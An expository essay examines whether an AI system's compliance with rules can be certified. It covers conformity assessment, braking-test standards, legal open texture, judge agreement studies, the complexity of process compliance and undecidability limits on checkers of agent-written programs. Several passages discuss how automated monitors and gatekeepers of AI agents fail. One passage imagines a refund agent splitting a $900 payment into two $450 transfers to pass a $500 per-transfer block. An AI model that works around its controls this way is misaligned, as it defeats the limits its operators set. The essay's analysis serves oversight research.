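# Can an AI system's compliance with rules be certified? Formal limits and how certification schemes respond

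## What a certificate of compliance claims

A certificate of compliance is a statement, backed by evidence, that something meets the requirements that apply to it. Buyers and regulators rely on such statements for goods they cannot examine themselves, such as electrical appliances, aircraft and meat. The procedure behind the statement is called conformity assessment. *Conformity assessment* (2020), published jointly by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, provides its standard vocabulary.

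Lawmakers have begun to require compliance checks for AI systems. The European Union's AI Act obliges high-risk systems in fields such as hiring, policing and the courts to pass a conformity assessment before they reach the market. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) object that neither this law nor its main counterparts elsewhere specify how much risk is acceptable or give a method for checking whether a system stays below that level. This practical objection leaves open whether anyone can establish, even in principle, that an AI system obeys a rule. The answer depends a good deal on what the certificate is supposed to claim.

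### The parts of a certification

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), an introduction from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes certification as a series of steps. Someone examines an object against stated requirements, gathers evidence such as a test or audit report, decides whether the evidence is enough, issues a statement, and in some schemes keeps checking afterwards. For AI, it helps to separate five parts: the rule, the system, the checker, the evidence, and the period and conditions for which the certificate holds.

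The rule is the legal or policy text as written. Before anyone can check compliance, someone has to derive a requirement from the rule, meaning a precise statement that a given system either satisfies or does not. The requirement can miss the rule's purpose. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard for coffee pots will not achieve electrical safety if it covers the cord but leaves out the heating element. The checker is any procedure, automatic or human, that examines the system and gives a verdict on whether it meets the requirement. The operating domain is the set of conditions of use for which the certificate is meant to hold.

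Automatic emergency braking shows how much these choices matter. The system detects an imminent collision through its sensors and brakes if the driver has not. Suppose that it recognises cars and pedestrians with a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights learned from examples rather than from instructions written by a programmer. Suppose also that the maker freezes the weights before the car leaves the factory, so that the same sensor readings always give the same output. In the United States, the rule is a 2021 act of Congress that calls for automatic braking on all new passenger vehicles. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), derived from it a requirement that the car not touch a dummy vehicle or a pedestrian mannequin in track tests at speeds of up to 100 km/h. NHTSA defends this requirement against carmakers'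 objections in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024).

The system here is the whole car. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' trade group, pointed out that weather and road surface temperature alone can change the stopping distance by 2.5 to 3 metres or more. Levy and Perl also use emergency braking as their example, but they certify only the network's recognition of pedestrians, so worn brakes would not affect their certificate. The operating domain matters just as much. NHTSA does not test in rain or when fog or smoke affects visibility, so a pass is no evidence of how the car brakes in fog.

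The second example is invented but ordinary. A company uses an AI agent to handle customer complaints. The agent writes short programs and runs them on the company's computers, and some of these programs pay out money. Company policy forbids the agent to pay a refund above $500. This rule is far simpler than the one for brakes because it only requires comparing two numbers, but the system is much harder to describe, since nobody can list in advance the programs the agent will write.

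The certified system may also soon change. Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that developers now change AI systems so often that an assessment by human experts is likely to be out of date as soon as they finish it. Certification schemes partly address this. ISO/IEC's vocabulary includes surveillance (repeating the assessment to keep the statement valid), suspension and withdrawal. Levy and Perl would require a new certificate after any material update or any change in the operating domain.

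### Four different claims

Two certificates for the same braking system can claim different things. The strongest claim is that the system never violates a given requirement within its operating domain. One counterexample is enough to refute this claim.

NHTSA's standard has this form on the test track, where the car may not touch the target in any run. Carmakers asked for a looser rule, such as a pass for avoiding contact in five runs out of seven, and cited an older brake standard that allows repeated attempts. NHTSA refused, explaining that the older standard allows repeats because human test drivers vary in how well they work the pedal, while in the new tests either a robot presses the pedal or nobody does. Carmakers also wanted NHTSA to tolerate contact at up to 10 km/h. NHTSA calculated that allowing low-speed contact would lead each year to 2,192 more minor injuries, 31 more moderate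 ones, 3 more serious ones and one more death in pedestrian crashes alone.

A car that hits the target at random in one run out of ten passes a five-out-of-seven test about 97% of the time, but gets through seven runs without any contact only about 48% of the time. It also gets through a single run 90% of the time, so a clean record on the track is evidence that a car never hits the target, but not proof. NHTSA accepts that real roads vary in ways that no standard can test efficiently. Even on the track, preliminary tests of 2025 models showed that the systems struggle to avoid contact consistently at high speed and in low light. In November 2026 the agency proposed, in *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, to move the deadline for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031.

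Levy and Perl propose a weaker certificate, which claims that the system breaks the requirement no more often than a stated rate. A public authority first sets the highest acceptable probability of failure, δ, and the range of input disturbances, ε, over which that limit applies. A statistical procedure then runs the network on many randomly disturbed inputs and computes an upper bound on its probability of failure. The system passes if and only if that bound is no greater than δ. For the braking network, the disturbances are glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, and δ is one failure in a billion hours of operation, a figure taken from aviation. One missed pedestrian would not refute this certificate, although a retest could. The scheme is so far only a proposal, and Levy and Perl report no measured failure rate for any real car. Their procedure also measures failures per disturbed image,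 while the target is set per hour, so the result depends on a further estimate of how often each disturbance occurs in an hour of driving.

Other certificates claim that the maker followed a prescribed process in building the braking system, for example that it recorded where the training images came from and reviewed every change to the network. Carnahan and Phelps describe a common form of this, management system certification, in which auditors compare an organisation's written procedures with a standard and then check whether the organisation follows them. A collision would not refute a process claim, though a missing record would. For this reason Levy and Perl complain that process documents make no falsifiable claim about what a system does. That seems logically right, but a demanding process can still be good evidence of how a system will behave. Makers of airborne software have to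 follow one called DO-178, and Levy and Perl themselves say that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft was due to a failure in software certified under it.

A certificate may also claim only that a named body judged the argument for the system adequate. The maker of the braking system would write a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. An assessor would read it, question it and sign. The certificate is true if the assessor reached that judgement, whatever the car does later, and its value depends on the assessor's competence and independence. Every certificate relies partly on such a judgement. Under ISO/IEC's definition, the issuer states that fulfilment of the requirements "has been demonstrated", which means somebody decided that the demonstration was good enough. A note to the definition adds that such an assurance is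 not in itself a legal guarantee.

If an absolute claim is true, so is every claim about a maximum rate over the same domain. Claims about process or judgement don't by themselves imply anything about how the car behaves. To draw that inference, one also needs evidence that the process tends to produce safe cars or that the assessor tends to be right.

### Who issues certificates

The maker may issue the certificate itself, as car manufacturers do in the United States. NHTSA does not approve or certify vehicles. A federal statute, *49 USC 30115*, requires the manufacturer to certify on delivery that the vehicle complies with the safety standards, and to fix a permanent label to it. The manufacturer may not issue the certificate if, exercising reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. Whether the certificate is lawful therefore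 depends on the manufacturer's care as well as on the car. NHTSA has run its own compliance tests as a check since 1968.

ISO/IEC calls a maker's own statement of compliance a declaration and reserves "certification" for statements by a third party that is independent of the maker and has no interest in the product as a user. According to Carnahan and Phelps, declarations generally suit cases where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with bad products. Penalties and recalls work only if someone notices the failure, and people may not notice when an AI agent overpays one refund in ten thousand.

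Third-party certifiers are often private bodies, and an accreditation body vouches for their competence and impartiality. Carnahan and Phelps note that accreditation bodies attest to their own compliance with the standard that governs them. Governments also certify some things directly. US federal and state authorities run certification programmes for products from meat to amusement rides, and in the European Union a national authority approves each type of car before its maker may sell it.

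### Sound and complete checkers

A compliance checker can err by certifying a system that breaks the requirement or by failing to certify one that meets it. A checker is sound if it never certifies a non-compliant system, and complete if it certifies every compliant one.

Suppose the requirement for the braking system covers day and night, but the checker tests only in daylight. The checker is not sound, because it will pass a car that brakes well by day and hits pedestrians after dark. A checker can also make the opposite error. Suppose it accepts only refund agents that choose from a fixed list of sums below the limit. This checker is not complete, because it rejects an agent that calculates the refund and then always caps it at $500, even though that agent obeys the requirement.

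Marino and Lane, who want software to take over much of the work of compliance, set out design goals for an automatic checker they call the Inspector. They consider wrongly passing a non-compliant system worse than wrongly failing a compliant one, because nobody then repairs the system, and penalties or actual harm may follow. Wrongly failing a compliant system leads to unnecessary repairs, which might introduce a fault. Marino and Lane therefore ask that the Inspector rarely pass a non-compliant system. This is a weaker requirement than soundness, which means that a checker never passes a non-compliant system.

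Soundness alone is easy to achieve, however. A checker that rejects every system is sound, since it never certifies anything, but it is useless because it would keep every braking system off the road, including those that would have saved lives. A checker that approves every system is complete but no more useful. The value of a sound checker depends on how many compliant systems it approves. If the checker is sound but incomplete, a rejection means only that the evidence was insufficient to show compliance, and the system may still comply.

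### Three questions about what can be checked

Arguments about whether AI can be certified often conflate three questions that have different answers. One is whether a single checker can judge all systems correctly. Logicians proved in the twentieth century that, for nearly any requirement about what a program does, no single checker can correctly judge every program.

It may still be possible to judge a particular program. For example, a refund program whose only instruction is to pay $10 can be proved never to pay more than $500. Whether a checker can judge a given system depends on that system and on whether someone can find a proof that it complies or an example of it failing.

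Checking compliance can also take too much computation. Imagine a frozen network that reads a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, each in one of 256 shades, and a requirement that specifies the acceptable outputs for every image. A checker could in principle reach the right verdict by trying every possible image, but the number of images, though finite, has more than 24,000 digits. Cleverer methods avoid trying every input but are still slow. Levy and Perl describe a comparison in which an exact method took hours on aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons and ran past a 24-hour limit on slightly larger ones.

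For the braking network, the main obstacles are the amount of computation required and the difficulty of stating a requirement that covers real roads. A verdict on the refund agent, however, has to cover the programs the agent will write, and if those can be any programs at all, the impossibility result applies to them. External limits on what the programs can do avoid this problem. For example, payment software can block any refund over $500, whichever program requests it.

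## Turning a legal rule into a requirement that can be checked

When a rule can be read in more than one way, someone has to choose a reading before compliance can be checked. Suppose a company's policy forbids "a refund above $500", and its payment software blocks any single transfer over that amount. A $900 order never arrives, and the company's refund agent pays the customer back in two transfers of $450, which the software allows. The agent has complied if the limit applies to each transfer, but not if it applies to the total refunded for an order. The policy's wording fits both readings, and a proof that the software works perfectly does not help anyone choose between them.

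### One duty, two verdicts

Many duties in the AI Act leave more choices open than this. Article 15, for example, requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy. It does not bind the braking system directly, because the Act leaves car safety to the EU's separate vehicle-approval law, but applying the same wording to brakes shows what an engineer would have to decide.

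The engineer first decides whether the duty applies to the neural network or the whole car, and then what "accuracy" means. It could be the share of pedestrians that the network recognises in photographs, or the share of encounters on the road in which the car stops in time, and it may or may not count needless braking as an error. Next, the engineer specifies the operating domain and the mix of situations within it. Finally, the engineer sets the level of accuracy that counts as appropriate and decides whether it applies to the average or to each situation separately. Each choice can lose part of the rule's purpose. For example, a car that stops for every shadow would meet a requirement that ignores needless braking.

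Suppose the maker tests the car in 10,000 encounters with pedestrians, 9,000 by day and 1,000 at night, which is roughly the mix on real roads. The car stops in time in 8,955 of the daytime encounters (99.5%) and 900 of the nighttime ones (90%). One engineer requires the car to stop in time in at least 98% of all encounters, and it passes with 98.55%. Another engineer requires at least 95% by day and at least 95% at night, and the car fails because of its nighttime result.

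Both requirements are reasonable readings of "appropriate". The overall average tracks the total number of people hit, while requiring separate figures protects people who walk after dark. Neither engineer has made a mistake, and more tests with the same results would not change either verdict. The figures here are invented, and setting a real one is a separate problem.

### Open texture

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the term "open texture" to describe how a legal term applies clearly to some cases while its application to others is unsettled. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a child's electric toy car, and looking up "vehicle" in a dictionary will not settle it.

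Hart gave two reasons why lawmakers cannot avoid this. They cannot foresee every situation, and so they have not decided what they want in the ones they did not foresee. Whoever wrote the ban was thinking of quiet and safety in the park, and had never weighed these against children's enjoyment of toy cars. When a child brings a toy car, somebody has to weigh them for the first time. In Hart's view, that person is making a choice, not finding a meaning the text already had.

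The split refund is one such case, since the policy's author probably never imagined an agent that pays in instalments. "Appropriate" is even harder to apply, because the refund limit has many clear cases, such as a single transfer of $10, while "appropriate" has very few until somebody specifies what something must be appropriate to.

### How far lawyers agree

Open texture would matter less if trained readers usually made the same choice. Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AIReg-Bench* on five Articles of the AI Act, including Article 15. They had a large language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems in eight fields, such as exam proctoring and credit scoring. They steered a third of the excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach. Three of six legal experts (a mix of law students, graduates and qualified lawyers)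 read each excerpt and scored the probability that the system complied with one Article, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. The experts disagreed most about Article 10, which covers the quality and handling of data, and Article 15. For one credit-scoring system, the three scores on the duty to manage risks were 1, 5 and 5.

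Some of the disagreement was about strictness. One expert leaned about 0.9 points towards non-compliance and another 0.6 points towards compliance, and excluding these two raises alpha to 0.786. The higher figure is reassuring about how well the other experts understood the law, but less reassuring for a maker who needs a certificate, because real auditors presumably differ in strictness too. The experts also had an easier task than an auditor, because they read a short description and took it as true, so they could not disagree about what the system did.

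Ten language models, most of them from 2025, rated the same excerpts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median score on 113 of the 120. A small OpenAI model, o3 mini, was far more lenient, scoring above the median on 54% of the excerpts and below it on fewer than 2%. The best models can therefore predict what a typical legal reader would say. No court had yet interpreted the Act, so these results don't show whether that reader would be right.

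### Judging a model by its developer's own rules

AI developers also write rules for their own models. OpenAI publishes a long specification of how its models should behave, with principles such as assuming that users have good intentions. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested whether judges agree on what this specification requires. They generated requests that force a model to favour one value over another and collected 5,000 answers from OpenAI's models. They then gave the full specification to three language models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and asked them to judge whether each answer complied.

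Two judges gave the same verdict on 68% to 77% of the answers, depending on the pair. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.42. The requests were deliberately difficult, so agreement on everyday ones is probably higher.

Zhang and colleagues read the disputed cases and found that most came from different interpretations rather than oversights. One user wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 judged that the answer complied because it contained nothing false, while Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet judged that it did not because leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. Claude passed another answer, about how banks assess loans, but o3 failed it for lacking a disclaimer about financial advice. Neither model was stricter in both cases, so correcting for a strict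 or lenient judge would not remove the disagreement.

Sometimes the specification seems to rule out every answer. A request may have a legitimate research use but also carry some danger, so that helping breaks a safety principle and refusing breaks the principle of assuming good intentions. No system can satisfy a contradictory requirement. How often this happens depends on how the judges' verdicts are counted. Zhang and colleagues studied the requests on which five OpenAI models' answers differed most. By majority vote of the judges, all five models failed on 9.7% of these requests. If one judge's objection is enough, the figure is 49.4%.

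More concrete criteria seem to increase agreement. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of software design, all nine AI judgements of whether a response met a specific criterion agreed in 86% of nearly 40,000 cases, with a kappa of 0.84. The tasks differ too much from Zhang and colleagues' for precision alone to explain the higher agreement, but one would expect more precise criteria to have this effect.

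Precise wording can also defeat the purpose of a rule. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used language models to judge 16 models against individual statements from their developers' specifications. It found OpenAI's statement on refusals, which asks for about one sentence and no preaching, straightforward to apply. But OpenAI's statement on imminent harm tells the model to try to prevent the harm, while also avoiding advice that could injure someone if it were wrong and offering only generic suggestions. The judges marked several models as non-compliant for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved the person's life. The judges had followed the wording closely, so the fault was in the wording, as it was in the coffee-pot standard that leaves out the heating element.

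### What automatic tools leave out

A small firm that cannot afford a lawyer may use a website that offers to check compliance with the AI Act. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026) examined 12 of these websites in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*. They also tested the eight that rely on questionnaires with six invented scenarios, from an email spam filter to emotion recognition at work, and studied the 48 resulting reports.

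Ten of the 12 tools help a user find out whether a system is prohibited or high-risk. Only four or five cover any given duty that a high-risk system must then meet, and only four cover Article 15. Most tools therefore don't require anyone to say what "appropriate" means. Tao and colleagues explain that the later duties require evidence about data, logs and tests that can't be collected with a few questions. On average, 65% of the sentences in the reports contained a hedging word, compared with 13% to 23% in collections of scientific text, although there is more reason to hedge in legal advice than in a biology paper.

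When the tools do give a verdict, they sometimes leave out part of the legal test. The Act restricts the use of real-time remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, for law enforcement in public places. In one tool, ticking a box for "real-time biometric identification" is enough to get a system labelled prohibited, even if a private company runs it for a purpose the ban does not cover. Another tool, a chatbot, wrongly classified a system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, a checker changed its verdict from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The researchers did not see any of the 12 tools check whether a user's answers were complete or consistent.

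A checker also needs facts about the system. Marino and Lane argue that an automatic checker's information must cover everything legally relevant, be current, and be verifiable when it comes from outsiders. Ordinary documentation falls well short of this. Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues (2026) tested a tool called TERE4AI in *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation*. The tool searches a project's documentation for 44 facts, such as the field of use and the degree of autonomy, and derives the system's risk level from them by fixed rules. A language model then writes out the duties that apply to that system. The documentation lacked 38 of the 44 facts for an open-source hiring tool and 39 for a program that analyses medical scans.

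Some of these gaps may be harmless, because several of the facts concern prohibited practices, and few manuals include a statement that the system does not engage in them. Others affect the result. TERE4AI classed the scan program as high-risk. Of five experts who considered the same question, three agreed, one thought the program was prohibited and one could not tell.

The five experts, who specialise in AI ethics and are not lawyers, also rated 37 of the 250 duties that the tool had written. A majority gave each of the 37 a high score for correctness and completeness. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was slightly below zero, but it is not very informative here because nearly all the scores were high and so hardly varied. An AI judge agreed with the majority on both criteria for all 37 duties, but a judge that approved everything would have done the same. These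 results are mildly encouraging about the tool, but they give no evidence that the AI judge would notice a bad requirement. Some experts also remarked that subjective wording left unclear how much a developer had to do and how anyone would verify it, so those duties still need to be turned into requirements that can be checked.

A formal translation can lose meaning even when the original text is clear. In an experiment for *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a language model translated programming-contest problems from English into formal specifications, which software can use to prove a program correct. Of the 527 translations that were formally valid, 191 disagreed with the original problem on at least one test case. The same model, acting as judge, approved 49 of those 191. A program proved correct against one of these faulty specifications could give wrong answers to the original problem.

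### The case for vague rules

Hart thought that lawmakers often have good reason not to write precise requirements themselves. Where cases vary too much to foresee, a legislature can require a "fair" rate or "due" care and leave an agency or the courts to work out what that means as cases come up. An accuracy figure written into the AI Act in 2024 would have reflected that year's technology, and changing it would take another act. The CPR example also supports Hart's view, because a court would have seen at once that the wording did not fit the case.

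This is a good defence of vague rules, but a weaker defence of certifying compliance with them. A certificate is issued before the product is sold, while a court may rule years later or never. In the meantime the maker or its auditor chooses the requirement, and a maker whose car does badly at night has a strong incentive to choose the overall average. If a court later decides that "appropriate" means 95% at night as well, the car will have been unlawful all along, even though it was correctly certified as meeting the 98% average.

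Standards bodies can narrow this gap by publishing a requirement in advance. The AI Act relies on them to write harmonised standards, and a maker that follows these is presumed to comply with the duties they cover. The standards were still in preparation when Marino and colleagues published their results in February 2026, so their experts may have disagreed more than later experts will. A standard can still miss the purpose of the rule, as the CPR wording did, and the standards body then has to revise it. Until a standard or a ruling exists, the most a certifier can honestly do is state which requirement it used and who chose it.

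### Rules that are already precise

Silvano Colombo Tosatto, Guido Governatori and their co-authors have studied when a computer can easily check rules that need little interpretation. In *Business Process Regulatory Compliance is Hard*, Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Kelsen treat a business process as a set of possible executions, each of which is one complete run through the process's tasks. Some tasks run in a fixed order, some may run in any order, and at some points the process takes one of several branches. Each task makes certain facts true or false, and they stay that way until another task changes them.

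An obligation in this model has a trigger that puts it in force, a deadline that ends it, and a condition to meet in between (called the requirement in later papers by the same authors). An achievement obligation requires the condition to hold at least once before the deadline. For example, a restaurant customer who has ordered must pay before leaving. A maintenance obligation requires the condition to hold the whole time. For example, someone with access to secure data must have valid credentials for as long as the access lasts. The duty to brake before an imminent collision is an achievement obligation, and the refund limit is a maintenance obligation that is always in force. A process is fully compliant if every execution meets all the obligations, partially compliant if at least one execution does, and non-compliant if none does.

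The paper's example is a process with four tasks and abstract facts, made concrete here as the work of a refund office. Task 1 reserves money for a refund. Task 2 refuses the claim and informs the customer. Task 3 logs the complaint and informs the customer. Task 4 closes the case and releases any reserved money. The process performs either task 1 or task 2, performs task 3 before or after it, and ends with task 4, so there are four possible executions. In the execution 1-3-4, for instance, there is a reserve but no log entry after task 1, both after task 3, and a log entry but no reserve after task 4.

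In the rule "refund money may be reserved only for a logged complaint", reserving the money is the trigger, a log entry is the condition and releasing the money is the deadline. The rule does not make clear whether the entry must exist when the office reserves the money or may follow later. It may follow later if the rule is read as an achievement obligation, but not if it is read as a maintenance obligation. The last column of the table adds a different rule that the money must stay in reserve from the time a complaint is logged until the process ends.

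| Execution | Log entry at some point before release | Log entry the whole time | Money in reserve to the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-3-4 | met | broken | broken |
| 3-1-4 | met | met | broken |
| 2-3-4 | met (never triggered) | met (never triggered) | broken |
| 3-2-4 | met (never triggered) | met (never triggered) | broken |
| Whole process | full compliance | partial compliance | no compliance |

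Certifying that the office never breaks the rule requires full compliance, because partial compliance shows only that the staff could follow the process lawfully if they did the steps in the right order.

With four executions, anyone can check this by hand. For larger processes, the difficulty depends on the form of the obligations. *Proving Regulatory Compliance* (Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and van Beest, 2022) sorts the problem into eight variants, according to whether there is one obligation or several, whether obligations are conditional or always in force, and whether they mention only single facts or also formulas that combine facts with "and", "or" and "not". Some variants are polynomial, meaning that the checking time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. When partial compliance is NP-complete, a checker can quickly confirm a compliant execution it is given,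 but no known method always finds one quickly. When full compliance is coNP-complete, a checker can quickly confirm a violation, but there is no known way to always show quickly that a process has none.

| Obligations | Full compliance | Partial compliance |
|---|---|---|
| One, always in force, single facts | polynomial | polynomial |
| One, conditional, single facts | polynomial | unknown as of 2022 |
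| Several, single facts | polynomial | NP-complete |
| One or several, with formulas | coNP-complete | NP-complete |

Full compliance is easier to check than partial compliance when obligations are stated in terms of single facts, because a checker can take the obligations one at a time and look for an execution that breaks each one. Colombo Tosatto, Governatori and Van Beest (2020), in *Business Process Full Compliance with Respect to a Set of Conditional Obligation*, showed how to do this without listing the executions, by examining small parts of the process and combining the results. Partial compliance can't be checked one obligation at a time, because each obligation may hold in some execution while no single execution meets them all.

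These results concern processes without loops, in which each task runs at most once. Checking such processes can still be hard because a short description can allow a huge number of executions. Thirty either/or choices in a row need only 60 tasks but allow more than a billion executions. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues used such choices to show that checking full compliance is hard when obligations can be formulas. They turned any logical formula into a process that sets each variable to true or false in turn, with the obligation that the formula hold throughout. The process is fully compliant exactly when the formula is true for every combination of values, and testing that is a standard coNP-complete problem.

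Partial compliance can be hard to check even when the rules restrict only the order of tasks. Colombo Tosatto and colleagues turned a map into a process with one task for each town. The process allows the tasks in any order, but the rules forbid one task from directly following another if no road leads between their towns. A compliant execution is a route that visits every town exactly once, and deciding whether such a route exists is a well-known NP-complete problem. Twenty towns can be ordered in about 2.4 billion billion ways.

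These results describe the worst cases, and an ordinary refund procedure may be easy to check. Many processes also meet the restriction to neat nesting without loops, including 406 of the 604 reference processes in a collection from the software company SAP.

Loops make checking harder. If the office may retry a failed transfer as often as it likes, there are infinitely many possible executions, one for each number of attempts. A checker can still succeed if the process keeps track of only a fixed set of facts that can combine in finitely many ways, because it can examine every combination instead of every execution. But the programs that the refund agent writes may also count attempts, add up amounts and store lists of any length, and then the number of combinations is infinite.

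## Why no checker can sort every program correctly

A checker cannot go through infinitely many combinations one at a time, but it can sometimes reach a verdict just by reading the program. For example, a program that adds up complaints forever and contains no payment instruction will never pay a refund above $500. But no checker can find an argument like this for every compliant program the refund agent writes and a violation in every other. The proof is short and needs little more than the fact that a program is a text that another program can read.

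### The halting problem

Some programs eventually stop. Others run forever, for example because they repeat a step until a condition is met, and it never is. The halting problem is to tell, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. No program can solve it, and *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (Hamkins and Nenu, 2024) sets out the usual proof.

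Suppose somebody has written a perfect halting checker. Given the text of any program and an input, it always finishes and correctly reports whether the program would stop on that input. A new program, called Contrary here, can then use the checker. Contrary takes the text of a program and runs the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. (A program can process its own text, just as a word counter can count the words in its own code.) If the answer is yes, Contrary loops forever, and if the answer is no, it stops at once.

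When Contrary runs on its own text, it loops forever if the checker predicts that it will stop, and stops if the checker predicts that it will loop. The checker is wrong in both cases, so it is not perfect.

Logicians call this a diagonal argument. The name refers to the diagonal of a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text as input. Contrary behaves differently from each program in at least the diagonal cell, where that program's row meets the column for its own text. The proof doesn't depend on how the checker works, so it covers a large language model running on a computer as well as a hand-written tool.

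Textbooks usually credit the result to a 1936 paper by the British mathematician Alan Turing. Hamkins and Nenu point out that the word "halt" does not occur in that paper, and that the American logician Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952. Turing proved a very similar result, that no procedure can tell for every program whether it will ever print a certain symbol. This older version fits certification more naturally, because "will this program ever print a 0?" is the same kind of question as "will this program ever pay a forbidden refund?"

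### From stopping to paying

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) extends the result from whether a program stops to whether it does harm. The same construction works for refunds. For any computation, we can write a program that first runs it, with no access to payments, and then pays a $600 refund. The program breaks the $500 limit if the computation stops, and otherwise never pays anything.

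If a refund checker could judge every program correctly, its verdict on this program would show whether the computation stops. The same method would work for any other computation, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Mathematicians call this kind of argument a reduction. In Alfonseca and colleagues' version, the last instruction harms people instead of paying them.

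The refund limit is already about as simple as a rule can be, so simplifying it would not help. The American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that nearly every requirement has the same problem. A behavioural property depends on what a program does and not on how its code is written, so two programs that behave identically either both have it or both lack it. Rice's theorem is that if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, the question of whether a given program has it is undecidable, meaning that no procedure always stops with the right yes or no.

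The standard proof, which *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces in a few lines, generalises the refund trick. Suppose an idle program, which runs forever and never does anything visible, lacks the property in question, and some other program has it. A third program can run an arbitrary computation out of sight and then behave exactly like the second. If the computation stops, the third program has the property. If it never stops, the third program behaves like the idle one and lacks the property. A checker for the property would therefore again solve the halting problem. If the idle program has the property, the same argument works with a program that lacks it.

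The theorem applies only to properties of a program's behavior. Whether the code contains a payment instruction is a property of its text, and a checker can settle it by reading the code. Alfonseca and colleagues leave out the restriction to behavior when they state the theorem for any property that some programs have and others lack. Under their wording, even whether a program is longer than a page would be undecidable. A company can avoid the theorem by allowing only programs without payment instructions, but it would then reject many programs that pay correct refunds.

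### What a checker can confirm

A checker that cannot give every verdict may still give some reliably. A property is confirmable if some procedure eventually confirms it for every program that has it and never confirms it for one that does not. The procedure may search forever on a program that lacks the property. Stopping is confirmable, because one can run the program and wait for it to stop. Running forever is not confirmable, because if it were, one could run both searches side by side until one succeeded, which would solve the halting problem.

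In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, Pérez-Acle (2026) applies this distinction to a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. Neither the gatekeeper nor the programs have a time limit, but the gatekeeper must back every verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. Pérez-Acle examines three requirements, which are easy to restate for the refund office.

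If a program breaks the rule "never pay more than $500", anyone who is told how many steps it takes to make the forbidden payment can confirm the violation by running it for that many steps. No general method can confirm compliance, however. Suppose a program runs a computation and pays $600 if the computation stops. The program complies exactly when the computation runs forever, so confirming compliance for every compliant program of this kind would require a general way to confirm that computations run forever, and none exists.

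"Never reveal the secret" is a harder rule to check. Suppose an agent knows which customers the fraud team has flagged, and must send the same messages to flagged and unflagged customers. In Pérez-Acle's model, the observer sees the messages and their order, but not their timing, and cannot tell whether a silent program has stopped. Some leaks are easy to confirm, such as a different first message. But a program could send unflagged customers a receipt at once and flagged customers the same receipt only after some computation stops. If the computation never stops, flagged customers get nothing, which reveals the secret, but the observer cannot confirm this leak because, however long they wait, the receipt might still come. Compliance is not confirmable either, since a program might publish the flag as soon as some computation stops.

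No checker can identify every program that violates the rule "eventually answer every customer", or every program that complies with it, because either task would require recognizing every computation that runs forever, which no checker can do. A program that answers customers only after a certain computation stops violates the rule exactly when that computation runs forever. A program that answers customer number *n* only if the computation is still running after *n* steps complies exactly when the computation runs forever. If the computation stops after a million steps, the second program never answers the millionth customer or any later one.

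Pérez-Acle also proves that a behavioural property is confirmable exactly when a finite record of visible actions can establish it. More precisely, a machine must be able to generate a list of finite records, each covering only finitely many inputs, such that a program has the property if and only if its behaviour begins with one of them. "Pays more than $500 at some point" is confirmable because a record can include such a payment, and nothing the program does later can undo it. "Never pays more than $500" is not confirmable because the next action could always break it. "Answers every customer" is not confirmable either, because a finite record covers only finitely many customers.

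A property is therefore not confirmable if the idle program, which never does anything visible, has it and some other program lacks it, because a program that has been silent so far may still act. The idle program never overpays and never reveals a secret, so compliance with those two requirements is not confirmable. It also answers nobody, so violations of the duty to answer are not confirmable either.

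Letting the checker make random choices does not help. Pérez-Acle shows that any randomised checker that was right with probability at least two thirds on every program could be turned into a checker that is always right.

### Wording a rule so that compliance can be confirmed

Pérez-Acle advises people who want to write certifiable rules to require something that a program visibly does. "Obtain a signed approval before paying" can be confirmed, unlike "Never pay wrongly", because once the record contains the approval and no earlier payment, nothing that happens later changes that.

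The advice works only if the rule-writer words the rule carefully. "Obtain a signed approval before paying" may mean that the program must obtain an approval, and do so before it pays anything. The idle program breaks this rule, and compliance is confirmable. But the same words may mean only that the program must never pay before it has an approval. The idle program obeys that rule, which is another "never" rule, and compliance is not confirmable.

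| Requirement | Are all violations confirmable? | Is all compliance confirmable? |
|---|---|---|
| Never pay more than $500 | yes | no |
| Never reveal the secret | no | no |
| Eventually answer every customer | no | no |
| For a given claim, obtain an approval, and pay nothing before it | no | yes |
| For a given claim, pay nothing without an earlier approval | yes | no |

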